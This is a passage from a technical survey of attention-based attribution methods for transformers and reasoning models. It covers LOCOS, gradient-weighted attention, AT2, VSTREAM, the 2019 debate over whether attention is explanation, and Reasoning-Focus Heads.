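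LOCOS measures only what a head adds directly to the final logit, not effects that pass through later heads, so it could miss the early-layer heads that Nguyen and colleagues found. When Gema and colleagues compared it with activation patching, the two methods agreed on only 2 of the top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 of 10 in Gemma-3-12B. Chance would give about 0.1 heads in common, so the methods are related but select mostly different heads. LOCOS could also give a low score to a head that collects the answer from several places in a reasoning trace, because traces often repeat their result and every repetition outside the chosen passage raises the amount that LOCOS subtracts.

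A head can also contain information about the answer without affecting the model's output. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) tried to improve mathematics answers by shifting the outputs of selected heads in the direction that separates problems a model solves from those it fails. An existing method, which selects the heads from which a simple classifier can best predict a property such as correctness, lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%. Dutta and colleagues instead selected the heads whose shift most raised the logits of words that tend to begin correct answers. This improved accuracy on school mathematics problems by an average of 16 points across three models. Correct answers often began with "To", so the shift may have helped largely by making the models write out some working.

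### Multiplying attention by its gradient

A gradient gives another estimate of a head's effect. The model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on an output token is minus the logarithm of the token's probability, and its derivative with respect to an attention weight shows how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Multiplying the two gives

$$G_{ij} = \left|A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}\right|$$

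which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. A weight of 0.30 with a gradient of 0.1 gets 0.03, but a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 2 gets 0.10. The estimate treats each weight as if it could change alone, although the weights for a query must sum to one. It also depends on how certain the model is. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's own logit is $p - 1$, so it is 50 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. After a long trace the answer is often nearly certain, and scores for different answers are then hard to compare.

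Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, calculate these scores at every output token to see how worked examples in a prompt mislead a model. They argue that looking only at the final answer would miss examples that influence it through the reasoning. Their formula adds the heads together before taking the absolute value, so a head that raises the loss can cancel one that lowers it. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, avoid this by taking the absolute value of the gradient in each head before adding the heads together.

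Tang and colleagues found that gradient-weighted attention gave considerably different results from attention alone. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contexts of up to 64,000 tokens that mixed facts needed for an answer, misleading facts and irrelevant documents. A score based on how often a token was among the most attended gave high scores to the irrelevant documents, whether or not the model answered correctly. Gradient-weighted scores were much higher for both kinds of facts than for the irrelevant documents.

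The comparison is not an entirely fair test of attention. The attention score counts only tokens that pass a cutoff, so it is not the same as an attention share. The gradient also comes from the loss on the correct answer, so when the model answered wrongly, the gradient-weighted score measured what could affect an answer the model did not give. Researchers who want to explain a model's actual answer should calculate the loss on that answer.

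Memory is the main practical limit. Tang and colleagues could process at most 12,000 tokens with eight 92 GB processors, because the method stores weights and gradients for every head, so they switched to gradients with respect to the token vectors at the model's input. Yan and colleagues found that a backward pass at every output token took too much computing time, so they switched to plain attention weights for their final method.

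Gradients can also rank reasoning steps without using attention weights. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares three ways of calculating the gradients on MATH-500 and reports similar results for all three, so the exact formula may not matter much for ranking steps.

### Learning a weight for each head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ablations of the text to learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), starts from the attention share $S_h(s)$ of a passage $s$ in head $h$, with the response as the query window. The passage's score is a weighted sum over all heads:

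$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, S_h(s)$$

If every coefficient $\theta_h$ is the same, this ranks passages the same way as average attention. Setting most coefficients to zero would select a few heads. AT2 learns the coefficients once for each model and then applies them to new texts.

For example, head A might put 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 of its attention on three sentences, and head B might put 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 on them. Averaging the heads gives the first and third sentences 0.35 each. With coefficients of 1 for head A and 0.1 for head B, the scores are 0.61, 0.11 and 0.16, so the first sentence ranks first.

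The coefficients also deal with part of the normalisation problem. If a head always puts 90% of its attention on a sink, a large coefficient can compensate for its small shares on the rest of the text. But each head has only one coefficient, so it cannot correct for changes in the sink's share from one query to the next.

Training works as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and have the model respond to each.
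2. Hide a random half of the source tokens, on average, by blocking attention to them in every layer and head.
3. Keep the response as it was, and calculate the new probability $p$ of one of its sentences.
4. Repeat this with 32 random sets of hidden tokens for each prompt.
5. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain visible.
6. Adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate as closely as possible with $\log(p/(1-p))$.

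All coefficients start equal, so training begins from average attention. Training maximizes the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual results for each response. Correlation ignores scale, so AT2 scores can rank the passages in one context, but a higher score in one response than in another does not mean a larger effect.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two measures. The top-5 drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring passages or tokens. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random ablations. They compared AT2 with average attention, a gradient method, and a separate linear model fitted for each new example on 32 to 256 ablations.

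AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients, and about as well as separate linear models that used a substantial number of ablations. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed poorly. But learning the weights is not always so important. In earlier work that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, average attention came close to the separate linear models for some language models and was very inaccurate for others. A researcher cannot tell which case applies without testing the model.

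Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new response is then more than twice as fast as a single pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights from saved vectors. If the alternative needs 32 passes per response, training reduces total compute after about 2,000 responses.

They also tested AT2 on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The sources included the trace and any text supplied with the question, and the target was a sentence of the final response. The questions came from DROP, which requires reasoning about short passages, and from a survey of opinions on global issues. Training AT2 on AGIEval, a general set of law, logic and mathematics problems, worked about as well as training it on the task itself. However, they limited the trace and response to a combined 4,096 tokens and excluded examples in which the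 model had not finished. The results therefore provide little evidence about the much longer traces that models write for hard problems.

The most useful heads were in different places in different models. Phi-3.5-mini had its largest coefficients in the middle layers, while those of Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model were spread more evenly. When Wei and colleagues tested attention interventions at five depths, the best attributions came from halfway through a distilled Llama model but from three-quarters of the way through Qwen3-8B. Choosing layers because they worked in another model is therefore risky.

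### Image regions in thinking models

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han et al., 2026) extends this approach to models that reason about images. While the model is still writing, the paper's method, VSTREAM, estimates which parts of an image each reasoning step depends on. It uses features from a separate vision model to group the image tokens into regions, typically between 16 and 128, each of which might be an object or a block of text. A linear formula then combines the attention each region receives in each head.

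Training again uses 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, and takes about 4.5 hours on one processor. The table gives average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task. AttnLRP traces relevance backwards through the model's layers, and TAM uses the model's intermediate activations.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
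| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient of the input image | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

VSTREAM is only slightly more accurate than the best slower methods, but it is about 80 times faster than TAM. It takes about as long as average attention and is far more accurate. A drop of 1.00 in log-probability cuts the probability of the generated text to 37% of its original value, while a drop of 0.29 leaves it at 75%.

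Average attention reaches an LDS of 0.40, but random scores reach 0.31, probably because any set of positive scores predicts that the model will do better when it can see more of the image. Most of average attention's agreement with the ablations therefore requires no information about which regions matter.

VSTREAM averages attention over the image tokens in a region, whereas AT2 sums it. VSTREAM's scores therefore don't account for a region's size, even though hiding a larger region removes more of the image. Kang and colleagues train only on examples with correct final answers but then compare successful and unsuccessful reasoning, so the learned weights may be less accurate for the unsuccessful cases.

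### What the learned weights inherit from ablation

Learned weights can only predict the kind of effect that the ablations measured. AT2's ablations keep the wording of the trace and the response fixed, so they measure direct effects. If an early sentence led the model to choose a method that later steps state explicitly, AT2 may give that sentence a low score.

AT2's training hides half of the tokens at random, which can also detect repeated information that removing one sentence at a time would miss. Suppose a trace states the number 12 in three places, and any one of them is enough for the answer. Removing one occurrence at a time has no effect, so all three appear unimportant. In random ablations, each occurrence makes a difference when both of the others are missing, which happens a quarter of the time. However, a text with half its tokens missing is unlike anything the model normally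 processes, and some of the measured effect may come from that disruption.

The formula adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent the effect of two facts that matter only in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out another limit of attention weights. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text that supports each word. When it generates "cat", its attention still includes the evidence for "dog".

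AT2 can fail on new tasks in ways the published tests would not reveal. A head that chooses between logical rules may do almost nothing in a training set of summaries and simple questions, so the ablations provide little evidence about its coefficient. If a later task depends on that head, AT2 may underrate the passages the head attends to. The results after training on general data are encouraging, but they cover only a few tasks and one reasoning model.

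A researcher can check whether the learned weights work on a new task by running a small set of new ablations. Running 32 ablations on each of 50 examples from the new task takes 1,600 passes through the model, and the researcher can use the results to calculate the LDS of the learned weights, of average attention and of random scores. If the learned weights do no better than average attention, the researcher should retrain them on the new task or use ablations directly.

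## Objections to reading attention as explanation

A profile of binned attention shows where a model's heads put their weight. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the bin with the most attention explains the output. That conclusion requires four premises:

1. A token with a larger attention weight contributes more to the head's result.
2. A position carries the information of its own token.
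3. The weights are the only ones that fit the output.
4. Removing the text with the most attention changes the output.

Researchers have disputed all four. Much of the dispute dates from 2019, before reasoning models existed, and its best-known experiments used small text classifiers, many of them built on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, updating a running summary. The experimental results are therefore partly outdated, but some of the arguments apply to any model with attention.

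### Weights and the size of value vectors

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a token's contribution depends on both. Token $j$ adds the vector $A_{ij}W_O v_j$ to position $i$, and the length of that vector is $A_{ij}\|W_O v_j\|$. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed value $W_O v_j$ of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed value of length 3 contributes 0.3.

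*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes norm-based analysis, which measures the length of each transformed value vector multiplied by its attention weight, instead of the weight alone. The paper applies this method to BERT, an early transformer that processes text in both directions, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation of the transformed values' lengths before weighting was on average 22% of their mean. In the head with the most variation, these lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

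Attention weight and contribution differed most on tokens with little content. BERT puts a lot of attention on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest value vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Attention sinks in current models also combine high weight with little content.

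Excluding sinks therefore answers much of this objection. For ordinary tokens, length was almost unrelated to weight, and random variation in length matters less for a bin than for a single token. If lengths vary independently by 22% and a head spreads its attention evenly over a 200-token bin, the error in the bin's average length is about 1.6%.

However, some of the variation is systematic. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words had longer transformed values, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the average length of its transformed value. Attention weights barely correlated with frequency rank (0.06). Attention share may therefore overstate the contribution of a bin full of common words and understate that of a bin full of names and technical terms. In a reasoning trace, this could inflate the importance of a conversational passage relative to a dense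 calculation. These measurements come from BERT, however, and would need repeating on a reasoning model.

Including the lengths also improved results on a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word to a German one. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments fell from 29.8% with weights alone to 25.0% with lengths included. A standard alignment program had an error rate of 28.4%.

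There are two ways to extend the method to a bin. One can add up the lengths of the tokens' contributions, or add up the vectors and then take the length:

$$\sum_{j \in B} A_{ij}\,\|W_O v_j\| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Big\|\sum_{j \in B} A_{ij}\,W_O v_j\Big\|$$

If two tokens in a bin contribute vectors of length 0.3 in opposite directions, adding their lengths gives 0.6, while adding the vectors and then taking the length gives zero. The second method is closer to measuring what the bin adds to the residual stream, but its results for different bins do not add up to the head's total, so they are not shares of that total.

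Neither formula shows whether a contribution favours the answer. A long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use. The LOCOS method of Gema and colleagues addresses this by measuring the effect on the answer's logit, but in their experiments selecting heads by plain attention weights sometimes worked as well or better. Correcting for values is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a better attribution.

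### Mixed information and the relay case

Binned attention labels each position by the token in the text, but heads attend to internal vectors. After the first layer, the vector at a position combines information from other positions.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT on 408 sentence pairs. They calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to small changes in each input token, and rescaled the results to add up to one. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

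A linear transformation of the last-layer vectors, followed by a search for the nearest input vector in the same sentence, still recovered 93% of tokens. So a late-layer vector at the word "bank" usually contains enough information to identify "bank", but it also contains much other information.

In the experiment, most of the information that came from other tokens came from nearby ones. This helps binned attention, because if information moves from a number to the comma after it, both are probably in the same bin. The sentence-level total would still be correct, even though a token-level map would credit the comma. But the texts averaged only 58 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about information that travels thousands of tokens along a reasoning trace.

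Long-distance movement of information is a more serious problem. Suppose a prompt states that a tank holds 60 litres. Early in the trace the model writes the note "capacity = 60", and much later the answer tokens attend to the note but not to the prompt. The note's bin then has a large share and the prompt's share is zero, even though the figure came from the prompt.

Whether this profile is misleading depends on which effect the researcher wants to measure. If the researcher changes 60 to 80 in the prompt but keeps the old trace, the answer will probably stay the same, because the note still contains 60. The profile correctly indicates this small direct effect. If the model writes a new trace after the change, the note will probably contain 80 and the answer will change. The profile would not show this total effect.

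A relay can also be invisible in the text. If the note is just "use the capacity from the problem", attention in an earlier layer may still have copied the number 60 from the prompt to its last word. An answer token could then get the number from that word without attending to the prompt. Changing the number in the prompt to 80 could change the answer even if the trace's wording stayed the same. The prompt would then have a direct effect under the usual definition, which holds the wording fixed, even though the answer tokens don't attend to it.

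### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace attention back through the layers. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the matrices together:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right)R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

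Attention rollout gives the prompt some credit in the invisible relay, where the answer position attends to a note but never directly to the prompt fact. Consider a model with two layers. In the first, the note puts 0.8 of its attention on the prompt fact and 0.2 on itself, while the answer position attends only to itself. In the second, the answer position puts 0.9 on the note and 0.1 on itself. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, so the answer's connection to the note is 0.45 and the note's connection to the fact is 0.40. Multiplying the two layers gives the fact 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, the note 0.27 and the answer position 0.55.

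Attention flow uses the same connections but treats each one as a pipe with a limited capacity. An earlier token's score is the largest flow that can pass between it and the answer. The route from the fact to the answer passes through pipes of capacity 0.40 and 0.45, so the fact's score is 0.40. The scores for the note and the answer position are 0.45 and 0.55. The three scores add up to more than one because each calculation can use the full capacity of the same pipes.

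Both methods follow only attention weights, so they ignore the multi-layer perceptrons and have the same problem with value vectors that arises in a single layer. Averaging the heads also creates routes that may not exist. One head may bring a number to the note while another takes unrelated formatting information from it, but rollout joins the two connections as if the number had travelled along both.

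Sinks distort rollout more than they distort a single layer. If every query in every layer puts 60% of its attention on the first token, the mixed matrices move 30% of the remaining weight there at each layer, and it stays there. After 36 layers, the rest of the text has less than 0.001% of the total weight. Excluding the sink and rescaling before multiplying avoids this, but the causal mask still moves weight towards early tokens at every layer.

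Attention rollout can also miss the prompt's influence when the model uses the prompt to write a number, such as "60", in a note and then uses that note to answer. The model predicts "60" at the preceding position, where heads can attend to the prompt, and the token then enters the model as a new input vector. Because that vector contains the number from the start, a rollout from the answer may stop at that token. Tracing the number back to the prompt would require a second rollout from the position that predicted "60".

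Computation also limits rollout and flow, which need the attention from every position in every layer, while ordinary binned attention needs only the rows for the query window. For a 4,000-token trace in Qwen3-8B, the flow network would have about 288 million connections after averaging the heads. Researchers could divide the text into sentences first and trace attention between those, but this treats all tokens in a sentence as interchangeable.

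### Alternative weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether different attention weights could produce the same output. They mainly tested bidirectional LSTMs followed by a single attention layer. The tasks included classifying film reviews, medical records and news articles.

"Attention is not Explanation" reports experiments that changed only a trained model's attention weights and kept its internal vectors fixed. One test shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was 0.006 for one negative film review. The predictions for many other texts also barely changed, even when the original weights had concentrated on a few words.

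"Attention is not Explanation" also searched for attention weights as different as possible from the original ones, while allowing the prediction to change by at most 0.01 in classification tasks. For one review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but both gave a predicted probability of 0.01 for a positive review. The search found very different weights for many of the texts. It was less successful for patients whom the model classified as diabetic, perhaps because a few specific words decided those cases.

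Jain and Wallace argue that a heatmap highlighting "waste" would mislead readers, because the same model could reach the same prediction while attending to "was". They acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that the attention layer would never produce many of the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found. Jain and Wallace separated the weights from the parameters that compute them and ran a new search for every text. For a long review, the search could adjust well over a hundred weights and had to preserve only one predicted probability. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguish an explanation from the only explanation, so finding a second set of weights that preserves the prediction does not make the first set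 false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) reports four tests on classification tasks. The first used models trained with uniform attention to see whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell by less than 0.01. The paper dropped those datasets because changing the attention weights can hardly affect a prediction if the model does not need attention for the task. On the diabetes dataset, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

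The second test used eight models, trained from different random starting points, to measure how much attention weights vary between training runs. The weights were fairly stable on short film reviews but varied considerably on the records of patients without diabetes, which makes the large differences Jain and Wallace found on those records less surprising.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. This test is stricter because one set of parameters has to work for every text. On the IMDb film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace's main claim therefore held in a fairer test on this dataset, although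 changing the attention weights affected the predictions more than their search suggested.

The fourth test used the weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows the F1 scores. The adversary's weights come from the same training setting as in the IMDb example.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
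|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights were useful on every dataset. The adversary's weights did worse than uniform weights on both film review datasets, but as well as the original weights on the anemia dataset. The original attention layer had therefore learned something about which words matter that the adversary's weights often lacked.

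Testing whether an LSTM's attention weights help a simpler model does not show whether the LSTM itself relied on the words in the way those weights suggest. The LSTM processes the whole text before it assigns the weights, so they may contain information about its prediction. For example, it could classify a review as negative and then give the most weight to the review's most negative word. The simpler model would benefit from that weighting even if the word had played no part in the LSTM's classification.

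### Why the weights are not unique

The LSTM experiments depended on particular tasks, but Brunner and colleagues give a mathematical argument that applies to any attention head with a long enough context. A head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, one per token. If there are many more tokens than entries in each vector, some vectors must be combinations of others, so different attention weights can produce exactly the same output.

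For 8,000 tokens and 128-dimensional values, a change to the weights leaves the result the same if it satisfies 128 linear conditions, one for each dimension. The weights must still add up to one, which adds another condition. At least

$$8{,}000 - 128 - 1 = 7{,}871$$

independent directions of change remain. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them non-negative.

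Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if a head attends to three tokens with one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an output of 0.15. So do weights of 0.925, 0 and 0.075, and weights of 0.85, 0.15 and 0. The middle token can therefore receive anywhere from 0% to 15% of the attention without changing the output.

The number of directions in which the weights can move does not measure how far they can move. A weight of 0.00001 can fall by no more than that, so a head that concentrates on a few tokens may allow only tiny changes in many of those directions. Brunner and colleagues point out that when all the weight is on one token, there may be no alternative set of weights.

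Binning removes most of the ambiguity but may leave the part that matters. With ten bins covering the 8,000 tokens, at least 7,862 independent directions change the weights within bins without changing the head's result or any bin's total, because keeping the totals fixed adds only nine conditions. At most nine other independent directions move attention between bins while leaving the head's result the same.

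Even one way of changing the attention weights without changing a head's output can be enough to change the interpretation. Suppose the number 12 appears in both the prompt and the trace, with the same value vector each time. If a head gives the two copies weights of 0.3 and 0.1, any other split of the 0.4 would produce the same output, including putting all of it on the prompt or all of it on the trace. Reasoning models often restate facts from the prompt, so such near-copies may be common.

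Researchers can calculate how much this matters for a given bin. For each query in a head, they can use standard linear programming software to find the smallest and largest share the bin could have while the weights stay non-negative, sum to one and give the same output. In the three-token example, a bin with the last two tokens has a share of 0.10 and a possible range of 0.075 to 0.15. If the range for the prompt were 0 to 0.6, researchers could learn little from its exact share about what the head's output depends on.

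But the argument only rules out the claim that the head had to attend where it did to produce the output. The model still computes one specific set of weights, which a researcher can read directly instead of inferring it from the output. Those weights are a correct record of where the head attended.

### Correcting the weights by projection

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the three-token example, the effective weights are 0, 0.03 and 0.06. The first token's weight drops from 0.90 to 0 because its value is zero. In BERT, the method removed the peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers, in agreement with Kobayashi and colleagues. Effective attention differed more from the original weights in longer texts. However, effective weights can be negative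 and need not sum to one, so summing them in bins does not give attention shares.

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a similar correction, called efficient attention, that also preserves the sum of the weights. Any two sets of weights with the same sum and the same head output have the same efficient attention, so the correction restores a unique answer.

They also claim to prove that the corrected weights are never negative, which would make them a probability distribution. The three-token example contradicts this. Its efficient attention is approximately 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092, which adds up to one and gives the correct result of 0.15 but includes a negative weight. The correction also raises the last two tokens' combined share of attention from 10% to 24% without changing the head's result. A binned profile of efficient attention could therefore look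 quite different from one of the original weights, with no clear reason to prefer it.

Naim and Asher tested their method on four of the datasets from the 2019 debate, using the same kind of LSTM. Replacing the original weights with the corrected ones typically changed the predictions by 0.02 to 0.03, which they attribute to numerical error. This mostly confirms the algebra, because the correction is designed to leave the attention layer's output unchanged.

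They then corrected both the original weights and the adversary's weights, and report that the two corrected sets were close when the adversary had matched the original predictions well. On the smallest dataset the match was poor, and predictions from the two corrected sets differed by 0.20. More fundamentally, the correction guarantees agreement only when two sets of weights give the same attention result. A classifier reduces that result, a vector, to a prediction, so two quite different results can lead to the same prediction. Efficient attention therefore addresses Brunner and colleagues' objection more directly than Jain and Wallace's.

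In their last test, Naim and Asher replaced each weight with one minus the weight, and predictions changed by 0.06 to 0.18. They conclude that efficient attention affects the output causally. But for a review of 179 words, the new weights add up to 178 instead of 1. Unless the researchers rescaled them, the test both made the attention result much larger and changed which words it emphasised. Either change could have affected the predictions.

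### Removing what receives most attention

The fourth premise is the easiest to test directly. Jain and Wallace removed each word in turn, ran the model again, and compared the ranking of words by change in the prediction with their ranking by attention weight. For the LSTMs, the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. It was about 0.30 for the IMDb reviews, which means the rankings agreed on the order of roughly 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

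Part of this disagreement between attention and the effects of removing words could come from the many words whose removal has almost no effect, because their ranking is close to random. But the same noise should also have affected the comparison with gradients, and the effects of removal still agreed much better with gradients than with attention on nearly every dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this part of the study convincing.

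Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. This does not change the earlier layers, so it measures only the importance of the vectors that the attention layer receives. The classifiers sorted product reviews, film reviews and Yahoo Answers questions into five or ten classes. The main classifiers used gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM.

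When Serrano and Smith removed only the item with the highest attention weight, the prediction usually changed more than when they removed a random item. This supports using attention as a rough guide. In their main model, though, neither removal changed the decision for 84–90% of texts. They suggest that the evidence was often spread over several sentences, any one of which was enough for the decision. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport three times.

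The next test removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should need only a few removals. The test compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. Attention often did better than random order but worse than gradients. In every model that combined information from neighbouring words before the attention layer, the texts for which gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

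The number of items that had to be removed to change a model's decision depended heavily on how much the model mixed information between words before the attention layer. Models that combined information across the whole text often kept their decision until most of the items were gone. Models that combined only a few neighbouring words needed fewer removals. Models with no mixing often needed only a few, and for them attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern. On the IMDb reviews, replacing the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately raised the correlation between attention and gradients from 0.37 to about 0.65.

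These comparisons suggest that attention failed to show which words mattered partly because information from those words had already moved to other positions. A transformer mixes information between positions many more times, so its attention may be even less reliable. Bins recover some of the lost accuracy if the information stays within a sentence, but not if the model has copied it to a distant part of the trace.

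The premise is also ambiguous when a text repeats its evidence. If the text states a result several times, removing one statement may not change the answer, even if the model used that statement in the original run. Because removal tests which text the model needs and attention records which text it used, the two differ whenever the text contains a substitute.

### What carries over to today's transformers

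The small text classifiers of 2019 had one attention layer just before the output, or two in some of Serrano and Smith's models. All information about the text had to pass through the last attention layer, so changing its attention weights was a reasonable test of whether they mattered. Qwen3-8B has more than a thousand heads, and the residual stream carries each position's vector past all of them. Shuffling one head's attention weights would often have little effect just because the head is a small part of the model.

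The finding that some tasks hardly need attention does not carry over from LSTMs to standard transformers. An LSTM combines information from different words before its attention layer, so it can still work with uniform attention weights. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions. Naim and Asher similarly point out that without any contribution from attention, a transformer could do no better than its multi-layer perceptrons. But this shows only that attention as a whole is important, and a particular head's weight on a particular bin may still be irrelevant.

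The main 2019 results also used additive attention, which computes scores with a small neural network, while transformers use dot products. Jain and Wallace report broadly similar results with both. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) found that additive attention was better at giving high weights to vectors with more information about the output. If anything, results from additive attention may be too favourable to transformers. However, the 2022 models were also small classifiers with a single attention layer.

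The objections about value vectors and mixing apply directly to reasoning models, since researchers demonstrated both in transformers. The problem of non-unique weights gets worse in long contexts. BERT's heads have 64-dimensional values and the texts in Brunner and colleagues' comparison had at most 128 tokens, so the weights could vary in at most 63 independent directions without changing a head's output. With a reasoning trace, they can vary in thousands. The removal results are the least certain to carry over, because they depend on how a model distributes and repeats its evidence, which only new tests on reasoning models can measure.

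### Plausible and faithful explanations

Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation convinces a person, while a faithful one correctly identifies what caused the model's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that alternative weights do not refute attention as a plausible explanation, and that plausibility should be tested by asking people. But they agree that alternative weights should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of how a model connects its input to its output.

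Serrano and Smith point out that an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful if it identifies the real reasons for the mistake. Naim and Asher define faithfulness counterfactually, so that a feature of the input explains an output if the input has that feature and the output would have been different without it. This is close to the definition of influence that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use for attribution.

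A binned attention profile can easily be plausible without being faithful. If the answer tokens attend mostly to the last calculation in a trace, the profile looks convincing because a person would also read the result from there. But the profile would look the same if the model had computed its answer a thousand tokens earlier and the last calculation only repeated it. Conversely, a faithful profile may look strange, for example if the model stored a result at a line break and the answer tokens retrieve it from there.

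Agreement with a reader's expectations is weak evidence that an attention profile is correct. It can also create false confidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite research in which explanations written after the fact increased users' trust in a system. To find out whether the model depended on a calculation in its reasoning, a researcher has to change the calculation or block attention to it, then check whether the answer changes.

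## What binned attention has shown in reasoning models

Researchers have used binned attention to make descriptive, predictive and causal claims about reasoning models. A descriptive claim is about where attention goes, for example that answer tokens attend more to the trace than to the prompt. A predictive claim links an attention profile to an outcome, such as whether the answer is correct. A causal claim is that the outcome depends on the attention, and testing it requires changing the attention and measuring the outcome. Most published findings are descriptive or predictive. When researchers did intervene, they usually changed the text or the model's internal vectors rather than the attention weights.

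### Reasoning-Focus Heads

Zhang and colleagues studied three distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, which are smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They first showed that the trace helps. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 94.1% correctly with a trace and 77.5% when the researchers filled the think block with a sentence declaring the thinking finished. Both figures exclude responses that ran past the token limit or had the wrong format, so they probably overstate accuracy on the full set.

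They analyzed attention in 100 responses per model from MATH-500 and 100 from WildBench, a collection of real user requests. The query window was the whole answer, the bins were the six segments of the context, and they first averaged the results over all heads and layers. The trace received a large share of the attention, the question a small one and the think tags almost none. They conclude that the tags probably mark boundaries rather than store a summary of the reasoning. But each share is a sum over a segment's tokens, and a tag has very few. In a 2,000-token context, a three-token tag with 0.3% of the attention would have a uniform ratio of 2. They acknowledge that the question's small share may also partly reflect its length.

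They then ranked the heads by how much attention each sent from the answer to the trace, and called the top ten in each model Reasoning-Focus Heads. Most were in the middle layers: 8–16 in the Llama model, 14–22 in the 7B Qwen model and 12–20 in the 1.5B one. Eight of the top ten heads for WildBench were also in the top ten for MATH-500, so the ranking is fairly stable across tasks. These heads are defined differently from receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences.

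Maps of one such head per model, on three problems each, showed a diagonal line because early answer tokens attended to the start of the trace and later ones to later steps. The line often stopped near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished a solution and was starting to check it. Some maps had several parallel lines, apparently for alternative solutions or checks.

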